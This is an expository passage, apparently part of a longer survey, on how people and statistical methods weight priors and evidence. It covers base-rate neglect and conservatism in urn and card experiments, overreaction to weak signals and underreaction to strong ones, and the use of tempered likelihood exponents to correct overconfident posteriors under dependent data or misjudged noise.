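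Benjamin pooled the experiments that used urns and similar devices and showed people the whole sample at once, and estimated d at 0.60. The estimate was 0.43 in the experiments that paid for accuracy, so paying people does not seem to eliminate base-rate neglect. The paid experiments also differed in other ways, so this is not evidence that payment makes the neglect worse. Eight studies in which people updated repeatedly gave estimates of d from 0.51 to 1.88, with a weighted average of 0.88. The pooled estimates of c are also below one.

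In estimates from repeated updating, the prior at each step is the person's own previous answer. Random error in that answer weakens its measured connection with the next one, which can look like base-rate neglect. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) has the same problem, because its participants had to judge the prior from a grid. It corrects for this by using the actual prior as an instrument, so the estimate uses only the part of the reported prior that tracks the actual one. Benjamin knows of two studies that made such a correction for repeated updating, and in both it changed the results little.

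### Applying the rule again and again

In a single update, a low d looks like a tendency to jump to conclusions. Over many updates it has nearly the opposite effect. Each posterior becomes the next prior, so a person with a d below one discounts the old evidence again at every step. After a series of observations,

log odds = c × (latest log likelihood ratio + d × the one before + d² × the one before that + …) + d^n × original log odds

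where n is the number of observations. If d is one, all the evidence keeps the same weight however old it is. If d is 0.8, an observation has about half its original weight after three more have arrived, and about a tenth after ten more.

Take again the sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 4, and suppose that every report favours A. Starting from even odds, the odds on A are:

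| Reports for A | Standard Bayes | Generalized Bayes (c = 0.5, d = 1) | Base-rate neglect (c = 1, d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1 million to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 486 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | 945 to 1 |

The generalized Bayes rule slows learning but doesn't limit it. Grether's rule does limit it when d, the exponent on the prior, is below one, because each update shrinks the weight of earlier reports. With a d of 0.8, the weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to 5, so any number of agreeing reports counts for less than five fresh ones. If each fresh report multiplies the odds by 4, odds that start even can never pass 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

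Real reports do not all agree. If A is true, one report in five is wrong, and the log odds fluctuate around an average that corresponds to 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent. From there, three wrong reports in a row lower the probability of A to 87, then 54, then 22 percent. A standard Bayesian who had seen eighty reports for A and twenty for B would barely change their estimate after three more for B. Benjamin and colleagues show that these fluctuations never stop, so a person with a d below one never becomes certain, even with unlimited evidence and the true hypothesis among those considered.

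The order of the reports also matters. A report for A followed by one for B leaves the probability of A at 43 percent, and the reverse order leaves it at 57 percent. Several experiments have found that people give the latest signals more weight in this way. Others have found that people give the earliest signals more weight than those in the middle, which a constant d below one cannot explain.

People who start above the limit on confidence become less sure even when a report supports their belief. For a sensor that is right only 60 percent of the time, the limit is odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure of A and receives a report for A drops to 94 percent, because discounting the prior lowers the odds more than the report raises them. Benjamin and colleagues call this moderation, and cite an experiment by Griffin and Tversky in which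 the drop was much larger. The prior probability of A was 90 percent, and participants saw the result of ten draws, each with a 60 percent chance of an "a" under A and a 40 percent chance under B. After six a's in ten, the correct probability of A is 95 percent, but the median answer was 70 percent.

A person who does not know about their own discounting can keep buying information without ever becoming sure enough to act. Suppose someone pays for each report from the weaker sensor and wants to be 95 percent sure before acting. If they start from even odds, they can never reach 95 percent, but if they expect to update correctly in future, the next few reports always seem likely to get them there. Benjamin and colleagues note that cheaper information can make such a person worse off, because it leads them to keep buying.

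The result also depends on how the evidence is grouped and how finely the person divides the hypotheses, neither of which matters under standard Bayes. Two reports for A that arrive together take a person with a d of 0.8 from even odds to 16 to 1, but the same reports one at a time lead to only 12 to 1. To illustrate the division of hypotheses, Benjamin and colleagues describe a manager who considers whether one employee is less effective than another, and who may split that possibility into "less effective but competent" and "less effective and incompetent". Suppose that the possibility has a prior of 1/2 and the manager splits it evenly. An uninformative signal then leaves its total probability at 50 percent if d is one, but raises it to 53 percent if d is 0.8, because an exponent below one increases small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones.

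### What could produce two exponents

Strzalecki explains the second exponent by adding a preference to the optimization problem that yields the generalized Bayes rule. Besides staying close to the prior and fitting the data, the person may like or dislike being uncertain. The solution then has two steps. The person forms the generalized posterior with exponent λ, which measures trust in the model, and then raises that whole distribution to the power d and rescales it. The evidence ends up with an exponent of λ × d, so

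λ = c ÷ d

A person who dislikes being close to certainty has d below one, a person who prefers simple, definite beliefs has d above one, and a person with neither preference has d equal to one.

Separate exponents for the evidence (c) and the prior (d) distinguish two people whom an experiment with equal priors cannot tell apart. If c is 0.5 and d is one, the person half trusts the model and does not avoid extreme beliefs. If both are 0.5, the person trusts the model fully but avoids extreme beliefs. Starting from even odds, both people give odds of 2 to 1 after one report from the better sensor, but only the first does what the statisticians recommend. An estimate of c below one is therefore not enough to show that people distrust the likelihoods they have been given.

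Dominiak and colleagues derive Grether's rule differently. In their account, a person discards the beliefs that the signal rules out, then chooses the remaining belief closest to the prior. The resulting rule depends on how the person measures closeness. One measure leads to standard Bayes, and another, which weights each hypothesis by prior^d × likelihood^c, leads to Grether's rule. But other measures lead to distortions that are not powers, so this derivation gives no particular reason to expect exponents.

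Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) derive a stricter condition in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*. A person could distort the prior and the likelihoods and then apply Bayes' rule, or apply Bayes' rule to the correct probabilities and then distort the result. If the two procedures give different results, the person may accept a bet when information comes early and refuse the same bet when it comes late. With at least three hypotheses, they prove that the procedures always give the same result only if the distortions are powers and the two exponents are equal, apart from fixed weights that favour particular hypotheses or signals. If the distorted likelihoods must also sum to one over the possible signals, the exponent must be one.

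The generalized Bayes rule fails this test whenever η is not one, because it leaves the prior undistorted. Yet a person who passes the test follows the generalized rule from one signal to the next, because they distort the original prior only once and then carry each belief into the next update at full weight. Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and the correct prior odds are 9 to 1. The person begins at 3 to 1, and each report for A from the better sensor doubles the odds, to 6 to 1 and then 12 to 1. These are the square roots of the correct odds, 36 to 1 and 144 to 1.

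## How strongly people react to evidence in experiments

Most experiments on the weight of evidence use two urns with equal priors, which isolates the exponent on the likelihood ratio. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Larry Phillips began this work in the 1960s with urns of red and blue poker chips. They asked people how probable it was that the chips they saw came from a particular urn, and modelled the answers by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c and leaving the prior at full weight, which is the generalized Bayes rule. Psychologists called a c below one "conservatism", a name that others also use for averaging an old belief with the Bayesian one.

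In a typical example from Edwards, one urn is 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red, and a dozen chips drawn from one of them turn out to be eight red and four blue. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. Each remaining red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the correct odds in favor of the mostly red urn are (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or 97 percent. Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is 70 or 80 percent. An answer of 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3, which would be right after a single red chip, so it implies an exponent of 1/4.

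### The size of the sample

Kahneman and Tversky asked a similar question in 1972 about two decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in deck A are marked a and the rest b, and deck B has the reverse proportions. Someone picks a deck at random and draws 8 a's and 4 b's from it. Each a has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of deck A, and each b cancels one a. That leaves four a's, so the odds on deck A are 2⁴, or 16 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 94 percent, but the median answer was 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. The implied exponent on the likelihood is ln(7/3) ÷ ln 16, or 0.31.

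Kahneman and Tversky put the same question to other groups with different numbers of cards, always keeping two a's for every b. The medians come from Benjamin's survey:

| Cards drawn | Correct probability of deck A | Median answer | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People gave almost the same answer to all three questions, so the exponent falls as the sample grows. When one deck was five sixths a's and the other five sixths b's, which makes every card more informative, the median was again 70 percent for all three samples. One simple explanation is that many people report something close to the share of a's in the sample, here two thirds. In a 1972 experiment by Marks and Clarkson, about two fifths of participants seemed to do this.

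Other experiments have found that the number of draws has some influence, but too little. Benjamin estimates that when a sample grows but its proportions stay the same, people's log odds rise with the sample size to the power 0.41. Four times as many draws should make the log odds four times as large, but in practice they become about 1.8 times as large, so the implied exponent on the likelihood falls by more than half. All nine papers Benjamin found that varied only the sample size reported more underreaction with larger samples.

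### Benjamin's estimates

Benjamin pooled 16 papers with two hypotheses, two kinds of draw and mirror-image urns, in which people saw the whole sample at once. For problems with equal priors, he estimated the exponent on the likelihood ratio as follows:

| Experiments | Average c | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| Those that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.028 |
| One draw only | 0.70 | 0.057 |
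| One draw only, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 0.078 |

The figures of 0.20 and 0.38 are slopes of lines fitted to all the problems, and they depend heavily on problems with very strong evidence, where people underreact most. The last two rows are more relevant to how people treat a single piece of news, but they are based on only 16 and 7 problems.

In eight papers where people saw draws one at a time and reported a belief after each, estimates of the exponent c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23, with a weighted average of 0.53. People who respond very differently to evidence can produce an average like this. In several such experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer after a given draw. If half the participants ignored a draw and the other half followed the standard Bayes rule, the average exponent would be 0.5, though no participant had used that exponent. Alexander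 Coutts concluded that the non-updaters accounted for the underreaction in his data, but other researchers still found underreaction after excluding non-updaters from theirs.

Psychologists proposed three explanations for conservatism. Phillips and Edwards thought people understood how strong the evidence from each draw was but had trouble combining the draws. A second explanation is that people apply Bayes' rule correctly to wrong likelihoods. In 1968, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how probable each possible sample was under each hypothesis. For samples of five and eight draws, the students spread their probabilities too evenly, and the beliefs they reported after seeing samples were close to what Bayes' rule gives with those flattened likelihoods. Wrong likelihoods cannot easily explain underreaction to a single draw, since people presumably know that a chip from a 70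 percent red urn has a 70 percent chance of being red.

The third explanation is that people avoid stating beliefs close to certainty. DuCharme found in 1970 that answers matched standard Bayes when the correct probability was between about 27 and 73 percent, but were too moderate outside that range. This explanation is also incomplete, because answers vary even when the correct probability stays the same. With urns containing 60 and 40 percent a's, the correct probability is 77 percent for samples of 3 a's in 3 draws, 4 in 5, 6 in 9 and 10 in 17. Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that people's answers were less extreme for the larger samples.

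### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin concluded that underreaction is "by far the dominant direction of bias". But in every experiment he surveyed with one draw and mirror-image urns, the draw pointed to the right urn at least 60 percent of the time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested much weaker evidence as well.

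Five hundred people took part online. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. The decks had opposite mixtures of diamonds and spades, set at 16 levels so that the card pointed to the right deck between 50.5 and about 95 percent of the time. Participants stated the probability of each deck, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a large bonus.

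When the card was right at least two thirds of the time, people underreacted, as in earlier experiments. Between 60 and 67 percent, they made no clear error in either direction. Below 60 percent, they overreacted, treating the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they really were.

Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of a card by the size of its log likelihood ratio. Their data fit the formula

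perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The power here acts on the log likelihood ratio, whereas the likelihood exponent multiplies it. To find the likelihood exponent that a person in effect applies to a card, one divides perceived strength by true strength. The fitted formula gives these values:

| How often the card is right (the correct answer) | Likelihood exponent | Predicted answer |
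|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.91 | 51.9% |
| 55% | 1.30 | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.10 | 60.9% |
| 64% | 1.01 | 64.1% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 75.6% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88.1% |

No constant exponent can produce this pattern, because an exponent of 0.8 implies underreaction to every card and an exponent of 1.3 implies overreaction to all of them. With any constant exponent, doubling a card's true strength would double its perceived strength, but in the experiment it multiplied perceived strength by only about 1.7. The estimated power of 0.76 has a standard error of 0.03, so its difference from one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

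An estimate of c therefore depends on the urns the experimenter chose. The same people will appear to underreact to cards that are right more than 64 percent of the time and overreact to weaker ones. Benjamin's average of 0.70 for single draws is a fair summary of the experiments he pooled, but it would be wrong to apply it where most news is weak.

The misjudgments also affected what people bought in another part of the experiment, where they could buy up to three cards before seeing them. When a card was right 52.5 or 55 percent of the time, it cost more than it was worth, but most people bought at least one. When a card was right 73 percent of the time, the best choice was to buy three, but 81 percent of people bought fewer. Some people may have bought weak cards out of curiosity.

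For the published version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) repeated the card experiment with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. They found modest base-rate neglect and the same pattern of responses to weak and strong cards as before. They also asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a hypothetical game as it unfolded. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence of who will win if it comes in the first quarter and strong evidence if it comes in the fourth. Compared with a statistical forecast, the fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter.

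In real markets, nobody knows the correct belief after each piece of news, so Augenblick and colleagues used a different test. They measured a belief's movement by the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and its uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a standard Bayesian, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. A probability that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back has moved without reducing uncertainty, and if this happens regularly, people are reacting to noise. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news was weak. In the last two weeks of an option's life, they moved by the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiment, but it comes from people with much more at stake.

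### More than two hypotheses

Underreaction to strong evidence also seems to depend on having only two hypotheses. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of bags of coloured balls from 2 to 11. People generally underreacted with two equally probable bags, but most overreacted with three, whatever the mixture of colours, and overreaction grew with each further increase in the number of bags. As with the playing cards, more informative draws led to less overreaction.

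An exponent below one does not explain the overreaction that Ba and colleagues report. With three or more hypotheses, such an exponent can move a single probability further than standard Bayes does, but they measure reactions by the average of the hypotheses, weighted by belief. In their example, an asset is equally likely to be any of five kinds, whose chances of a price rise are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. After one rise, standard Bayes moves the average chance from 50 to 54 percent, while an exponent of 0.5 moves it to only 52. When the hypotheses are ordered from worst to best like this, a smaller exponent always means a smaller move in the average, so a single exponent would have to be above one to move it past 54 percent.

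Ba and colleagues explain the results by attention and imprecision. After a price rise, people think mostly about the asset that best fits it, the one with a 70 percent chance of rising, and give it too much probability. They also process the numbers imprecisely, which makes them less sensitive to the evidence. Imprecision matters more than attention when there are two hypotheses, but less when there are many.

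More recent work suggests that the pattern for weak and strong signals has exceptions too. According to Bastianello and Imas, in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people start from the signal strength they expect from experience and adjust it only for the features of the problem they notice. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but those who neglect several can overreact to both.

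### Do participants doubt what they hear?

Bordalo et al., in *How People Use Statistics*, find it striking that people make errors even when they have all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. Those numbers are correct, so statisticians' reasons for using a smaller exponent can excuse the errors only if participants doubt the experimenter's description.

Adam Corner, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn proposed in 2010 that participants don't fully trust the evidence they are given in experiments. Sources outside the laboratory are rarely perfectly reliable, and people who bring the same caution to an experiment will discount the evidence. Their apparent conservatism would then be standard Bayesian updating that reasonably allows for the possibility of being misled.

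Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, turn the idea into a model. The person trusts the stated likelihoods with probability τ and otherwise expects the signal to come from some other process, so the likelihood they use is

τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the other process

Suppose a signal has a stated accuracy of 80 percent, τ is 5/9, and the other process is a coin toss. The person treats the signal as right 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3 of the time. Its likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2, as it would with an exponent of 0.5.

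Noor and Yang prove that if the other process is uninformative, as a coin toss is, the person never overreacts to any signal, so this version of distrust can't explain the overreaction to weak cards. A person who instead suspects that the card is right 64 percent of the time, whatever the experimenter says, would overreact to weaker cards and underreact to stronger ones. But this explanation fits the numbers poorly. If trust is 0.72, which roughly matches the answers for the 80 percent card, the answer for the 51 percent card should be about 55 percent, but the fitted formula gives 52. The suspicion is also odd, because the participant would have to think that a nearly uninformative card was better than advertised.

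The effect of sample size is also hard to explain by distrust. If people suspect each draw separately of being a coin toss, the implied exponent should be the same for 6 cards as for 60, but in Kahneman and Tversky's problem it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. If people instead suspect that the whole sample is a series of coin tosses, a large sample should increase their trust, because 40 a's in 60 fits deck A much better than it fits a fair coin. To give the median answers, people would need an initial trust of about 63 percent with 6 cards, 44 percent with 12 and 4 percent with 60. There is no reason for initial trust to depend so strongly on the number of cards in the question. The question was also hypothetical, so there was no draw to distrust. In many other experiments that found underreaction, participants watched the experimenter draw the chips.

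Distrust of the likelihoods is more plausible when they are less certain. In some early experiments, participants estimated the likelihoods themselves, such as the probability of a particular reconnaissance report if war was coming, and then updated less than their estimates implied. Benjamin points out that they may have been unsure of these estimates. If so, it is wrong to judge their updating by applying Bayes' rule to the estimates as if they were exact, and a smaller reaction may have been reasonable.

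### Imprecise judgment of strength

The rival explanation, cognitive imprecision, is that people perceive the strength of evidence with random error. A participant can easily see that a spade favours the green deck, but it is harder to judge by how much when the green deck has, say, 900 spades among 1,665 cards and the purple deck has 765. Augenblick and colleagues assume that the participant has a noisy impression of the strength and some idea of how strong such signals usually are, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Weak signals then seem stronger than they are, and strong signals weaker. On a logarithmic scale, the power of 0.76 means that the impression gets 76 percent of the weight and the usual strength gets 24 percent.

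Several results fit this account. People came closer to standard Bayes for both weak and strong cards if they scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, had more practice, or made errors that varied less from card to card, although that last comparison may be partly mechanical. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber also linked underreaction to strong evidence with cognitive imprecision in a 2023 paper. Using a question adapted from theirs, Augenblick and colleagues found that participants who were less certain of their own answers overreacted more to weak cards and underreacted more to strong ones. When a card carried no information, 69 of 72 participants answered exactly 50 percent, which suggests that the errors come from misjudging the strength of evidence and not from a reluctance to answer 50 percent.

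Imprecision also partly justifies departing from Bayes' rule, because people who can't measure the strength of evidence exactly will make smaller errors on average if they adjust their impression towards a typical value. Their answers are still wrong by the experiment's standard, and they earn less than someone who could do the calculation. This argument supports an exponent below one only for strong evidence; for weak evidence it supports an exponent above one, the opposite of the adjustment one would make out of caution about a misspecified model.

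### How to tell the explanations apart

Noor and Yang's model can be tested by making a signal rarer without changing its likelihood ratio. Under standard Bayes, Grether's rule and Augenblick and colleagues' model of imprecision, only the ratio matters, but for someone with limited trust, rarity matters too. Noor and Yang compare a request for money from a relative with one from an acquaintance. Suppose the relative would ask with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and the acquaintance with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. If genuine, either request doubles the odds of need. If there is a 1 percent chance that the message comes from a scammer, who always asks for money, the likelihood ratio is still 1.97 for the relative but falls to 1.01 for the acquaintance.

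Lee Roy Beach ran an experiment of this kind in 1968, using a red and a green deck of cards marked with six different letters. For one group, an F had a probability of 0.03 in the red deck and 0.06 in the green one. For another group, the probabilities were 0.16 and 0.32. The likelihood ratio was 2 in both cases, but people underreacted more when the probabilities were small. Limited trust in the stated probabilities would produce this pattern. If people are 90 percent sure of them and otherwise think that all six letters are equally likely, the implied exponents are 0.69 for the rare F and 0.92 for the common one. But small probabilities may also be harder to compare, so the result doesn't rule out a more general imprecision.

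Noor and Yang also report on a 2026 experiment by Hu that looked at beliefs after sequences of different lengths. In it, 95 percent of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the stated process. People who neglect sample size might also behave this way, even if they trust the process.

A better experiment would vary trust and difficulty separately. Some participants could check the urn and draw the chips themselves, which should raise the exponent on strong evidence if distrust is holding it down. Others could be given the likelihood ratio ("this card is four times as probable if the deck is green"), which should help if the problem is imprecision. If neither change made much difference, the difficulty would probably be in the last step, combining the evidence into a probability.

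## Why standard Bayes becomes overconfident when data are dependent or noise is misjudged

Outside urn experiments, statisticians often multiply likelihoods as if the observations were independent when some of them share a source of error, and they often have to guess how noisy each observation is. Wrongly assuming independence or underestimating the noise can make standard Bayes much too certain. Raising the likelihood to a suitable power can correct these mistakes exactly, but only in some cases.

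### Copied evidence

The simplest kind of dependence is copying. If every observation appears k times and an analyst treats the copies as independent, they in effect raise the likelihood of each hypothesis to the kth power. An exponent of 1/k cancels that power for any model and prior. Suppose five newspapers print the same report from the sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. Counting them as five reports gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. An exponent of 1/5 brings the odds back to 4 to 1, which is correct for a single report.

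This works only if every report has the same number of copies. Suppose three newspapers repeat one report for A, while two other reports, which appear once each, favour B. The correct odds are 4 to 1 for B, but an analyst who counts five independent reports gets 4 to 1 for A. No single exponent can correct this, because the evidence still favours A under any positive exponent. The analyst has to find out which reports are copies and give only those an exponent of 1/3.

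### Errors that observations share

More often, observations share only part of their error. Suppose someone weighs an object n times on one scale. Each reading equals the true weight μ plus an error with variance σ². A fraction ρ of that variance comes from an unknown calibration error that is the same every time, and the rest comes from independent noise in each reading. The errors of any two readings then have correlation ρ.

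Averaging the readings reduces the fresh noise but does nothing about the calibration error, so the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If all the errors are Gaussian, the average contains everything the readings reveal about μ, and the correct likelihood is a Gaussian curve with this variance. Someone who treats the readings as independent uses a variance of σ²/n, which leaves out the factor in square brackets. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power η divides its variance by η, so the exponent that exactly corrects the mistake is

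η = 1 ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1 and a σ of 2 grams, the formula gives these values:

| Readings | Exact exponent | Equivalent number of independent readings | Standard deviation of the average, if independent | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 g | 2.00 g |
| 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.60 g | 0.85 g |
| 101 | 0.091 | 9.2 | 0.20 g | 0.66 g |
| 1,001 | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 0.06 g | 0.64 g |

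The equivalent number of independent readings is n times the exponent. It never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, because more readings do not remove the calibration error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for a decision maker who combines estimates from several sources, and found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". For example, if experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group is never worth more than two independent experts, however large it is.

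A constant exponent therefore cannot correct an error that all the observations share. An exponent of 0.5 is right for 11 readings, but it gives 1,001 readings the weight of about 500 independent ones when they contain less information than 10 would. The exponent has to keep falling as the number of readings, n, grows, eventually in proportion to 1/n, as it does in Miller and Dunson's coin example.

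A constant exponent does work if each shared error affects only a fixed number of observations. Suppose pupils come in classes of 25, and their test scores have a correlation of 0.1 within a class and none between classes. The exact exponent for estimating the average score is 1/(1 + 24 × 0.1), or 0.29, however many classes there are. Each new class brings its own error, and these errors average out.

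### Noise that is larger than assumed

Now suppose that the readings are independent but noisier than the analyst thinks. She assumes a variance of σ² when it is really s². If her prior is flat, her posterior for μ has a variance of σ²/n, but the average reading actually varies from one set of readings to the next with a variance of s²/n. An exponent of η changes the posterior variance to σ²/(ηn), so the two match when

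η = σ² ÷ s²

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) uses this as its introductory example. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2 grams and it is really 4, the right exponent is 1/4. Using this exponent is equivalent to entering the correct variance, so the right exponent is the same for any number of readings and any prior.

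Coverage is the usual measure of this overconfidence. A 95 percent credible interval is a range that contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. Its coverage is how often such intervals would contain the value the analyst wants to estimate if she repeated the study many times. In large samples from a correctly specified model, coverage is normally close to 95 percent. In this example, the interval extends 1.96 *assumed* standard deviations on either side of the average, which is only 0.98 actual standard deviations, so its coverage is 67 percent. If the noise had five times the assumed standard deviation, coverage would be 30 percent, and at ten times, 16 percent. More readings do not improve coverage, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate. If the noise is smaller than assumed, the intervals are too wide, and the right exponent is above one.

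When measurements of the same quantity disagree more than their stated errors allow, the Particle Data Group, which compiles particle physics measurements, routinely multiplies the errors by a factor S. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) defines S as the square root of the ratio of χ² to the degrees of freedom. χ² is the sum of the squared deviations from the average, each divided by its stated variance, and the degrees of freedom are the number of measurements minus one. If the errors are Gaussian, multiplying them by S is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/S². For five measurements with a χ² of 16, S is 2 and the power is 1/4.

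The scatter of the data can reveal misjudged noise but not a shared error. Readings from one badly calibrated scale differ only through their independent noise. With ρ at 0.1, their variance around their own average is about 0.9σ², so they agree slightly better than the analyst expects. She needs a further check, such as a second scale or an object of known weight, to detect the calibration error.

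### The general result

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the same mismatch can occur in any smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. In large samples, the posterior is close to a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the data are most probable. That estimate approaches the KL-best value whether or not the model is true. (The theorem applies only if the posterior concentrates there quickly enough, and Grünwald's main argument concerns cases where it does not.)

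For a single parameter, the two spreads depend on two numbers. One is V, the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, which is large if the fit quickly gets worse as the parameter moves away from its best value. The other is J, the variance across observations of the slope of the log likelihood at that value. It is large if individual observations pull the estimate strongly in different directions. Then

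variance of the posterior ≈ 1 ÷ (nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated samples ≈ J ÷ (nV²)

When the model is true, J equals V and the two variances are the same, but when it is wrong, J can be larger or smaller than V. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature, so it does not increase when the observations vary more than the model predicts. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the Gaussian example to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 100 percent. If the goal is to find the KL-best value, the intervals have the right centre but the wrong width.

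An exponent changes the posterior variance to 1/(ηnV). As Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, recount, a fixed exponent rescales the variance of the limiting distribution and leaves its mean unchanged. So in one dimension there is always an exponent that matches the two spreads in large samples:

η = V ÷ J

For the Gaussian with misjudged noise, V is 1/σ² and J is s²/σ⁴, so V/J is again σ²/s². The formula also applies to counts, for which the standard model is the Poisson, where the variance equals the mean. If a call centre receives an average of 10 calls an hour, with a variance of 30, then V/J is 10/30 and the right exponent is 1/3. With an exponent of 1, 95 percent intervals for the average would cover the true value only about 74 percent of the time.

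### Several parameters at once

A single exponent usually fails when the same data inform several parameters. Suppose someone weighs two objects 50 times each on the scale with ρ at 0.1 to estimate their average weight and the difference between them. The calibration error affects the average but cancels out of the difference. The exact exponent is 1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 0.092, for the average and 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, for the difference. The second is above one because the assumed noise variance still includes the calibration error. Using 0.092 for both makes the interval for the difference about 3.5 times too wide, while using 1.11 for both makes the interval for the average about 3.5 times too narrow.

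With several parameters, V and J become matrices. The covariance matrix of the posterior is V⁻¹/(ηn), and that of the estimates is V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. According to *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (Tamano and Tomo, 2025), one exponent can make these covariances equal only when J is proportional to V. The standard posterior is then overconfident by the same factor in every direction. Copying every observation k times meets this condition if the model is otherwise correct, since J is then k times V, but most other mistakes do not meet it.

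*Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (Cooley, Davison and Ribatet, 2009) uses a simulation to show how much a single exponent can achieve. The application is extreme rainfall at many sites, where there is usually a usable formula for the joint probability of each pair of readings but not for all of them together. A common solution is to multiply the pair probabilities as if the pairs were independent. With 20 sites, each reading belongs to 19 pairs, so this counts the same evidence many times.

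To measure the effect, Cooley and colleagues simulated simpler Gaussian data, for which they could also calculate the full likelihood. They generated 500 data sets, each with 50 sets of readings from 20 locations, and estimated the mean, the variance, and the range over which the correlation between locations fades. The 95 percent intervals had these coverages:

| Method | Mean | Variance | Range |
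|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Pairs, no correction | 16% | 21% | 37% |
| Pairs, one exponent | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| Pairs, matrix adjustment | 94% | 93% | 94% |

To choose the single exponent, they estimated the factor by which the posterior was overconfident in each direction and took one over the average. This fixed most of the problem, but the intervals were still too narrow for the mean and too wide for the range. The matrix adjustment stretches the likelihood around its peak by a different amount in each direction to match the whole sandwich covariance. Updating each parameter in turn with its own exponent, recalculated as the other parameters changed, worked nearly as well, with coverages of 95, 92 and 93 percent.

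Tamano and Tomo make a similar adjustment after computing the posterior, by moving random draws from it towards or away from its centre. In large samples, the final spread then does not depend on the initial exponent, so the analyst need not choose it carefully. Cooley and colleagues point out that the plain exponent leaves every peak of the likelihood in place, while the matrix adjustment moves all but the highest. The exponent may therefore be the better choice when the posterior has several peaks.

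### The KL-best hypothesis stays where it is

These corrections all change the width of the posterior, but they do not bring the KL-best hypothesis closer to the truth, because multiplying every hypothesis's average logarithmic loss by η does not change which hypothesis has the smallest loss.

This matters when a few bad records have a large influence. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to an observation approaches zero, so outliers can greatly change which parameter value is KL-best. Suppose objects weigh about 100 grams, but a clerk records 5 percent of the weights as 200. For a Gaussian model, the KL-best mean is 105 grams at every exponent. A model with heavier tails, which gives extreme values more probability, would bring the estimate closer to 100.

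If the KL-best value is not what the analyst wants to know, correcting the spread gives her good intervals for the wrong quantity. Wu and Martin simulated patients who had some measured improvement and reported whether they felt that their treatment had worked. The aim was to find the improvement at which half of patients feel that it worked. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in medical statistics, to data from a curve of a different shape. In the most severe case, even a method designed to produce the right coverage gave these results for 95 percent intervals:

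| Patients | Average exponent | Coverage | Average length of interval | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 74% | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 53% | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 24% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The intervals halved in length, but the error barely fell because most of it came from the shape of the curve. Three other ways of choosing the exponent gave at most 29 percent coverage with 400 patients. Wu and Martin restored coverage to about 96 percent by replacing the logistic curve with a loss that counts the patients a given threshold misclassifies. The value that minimizes this loss is the threshold they wanted, so the intervals had the right target.

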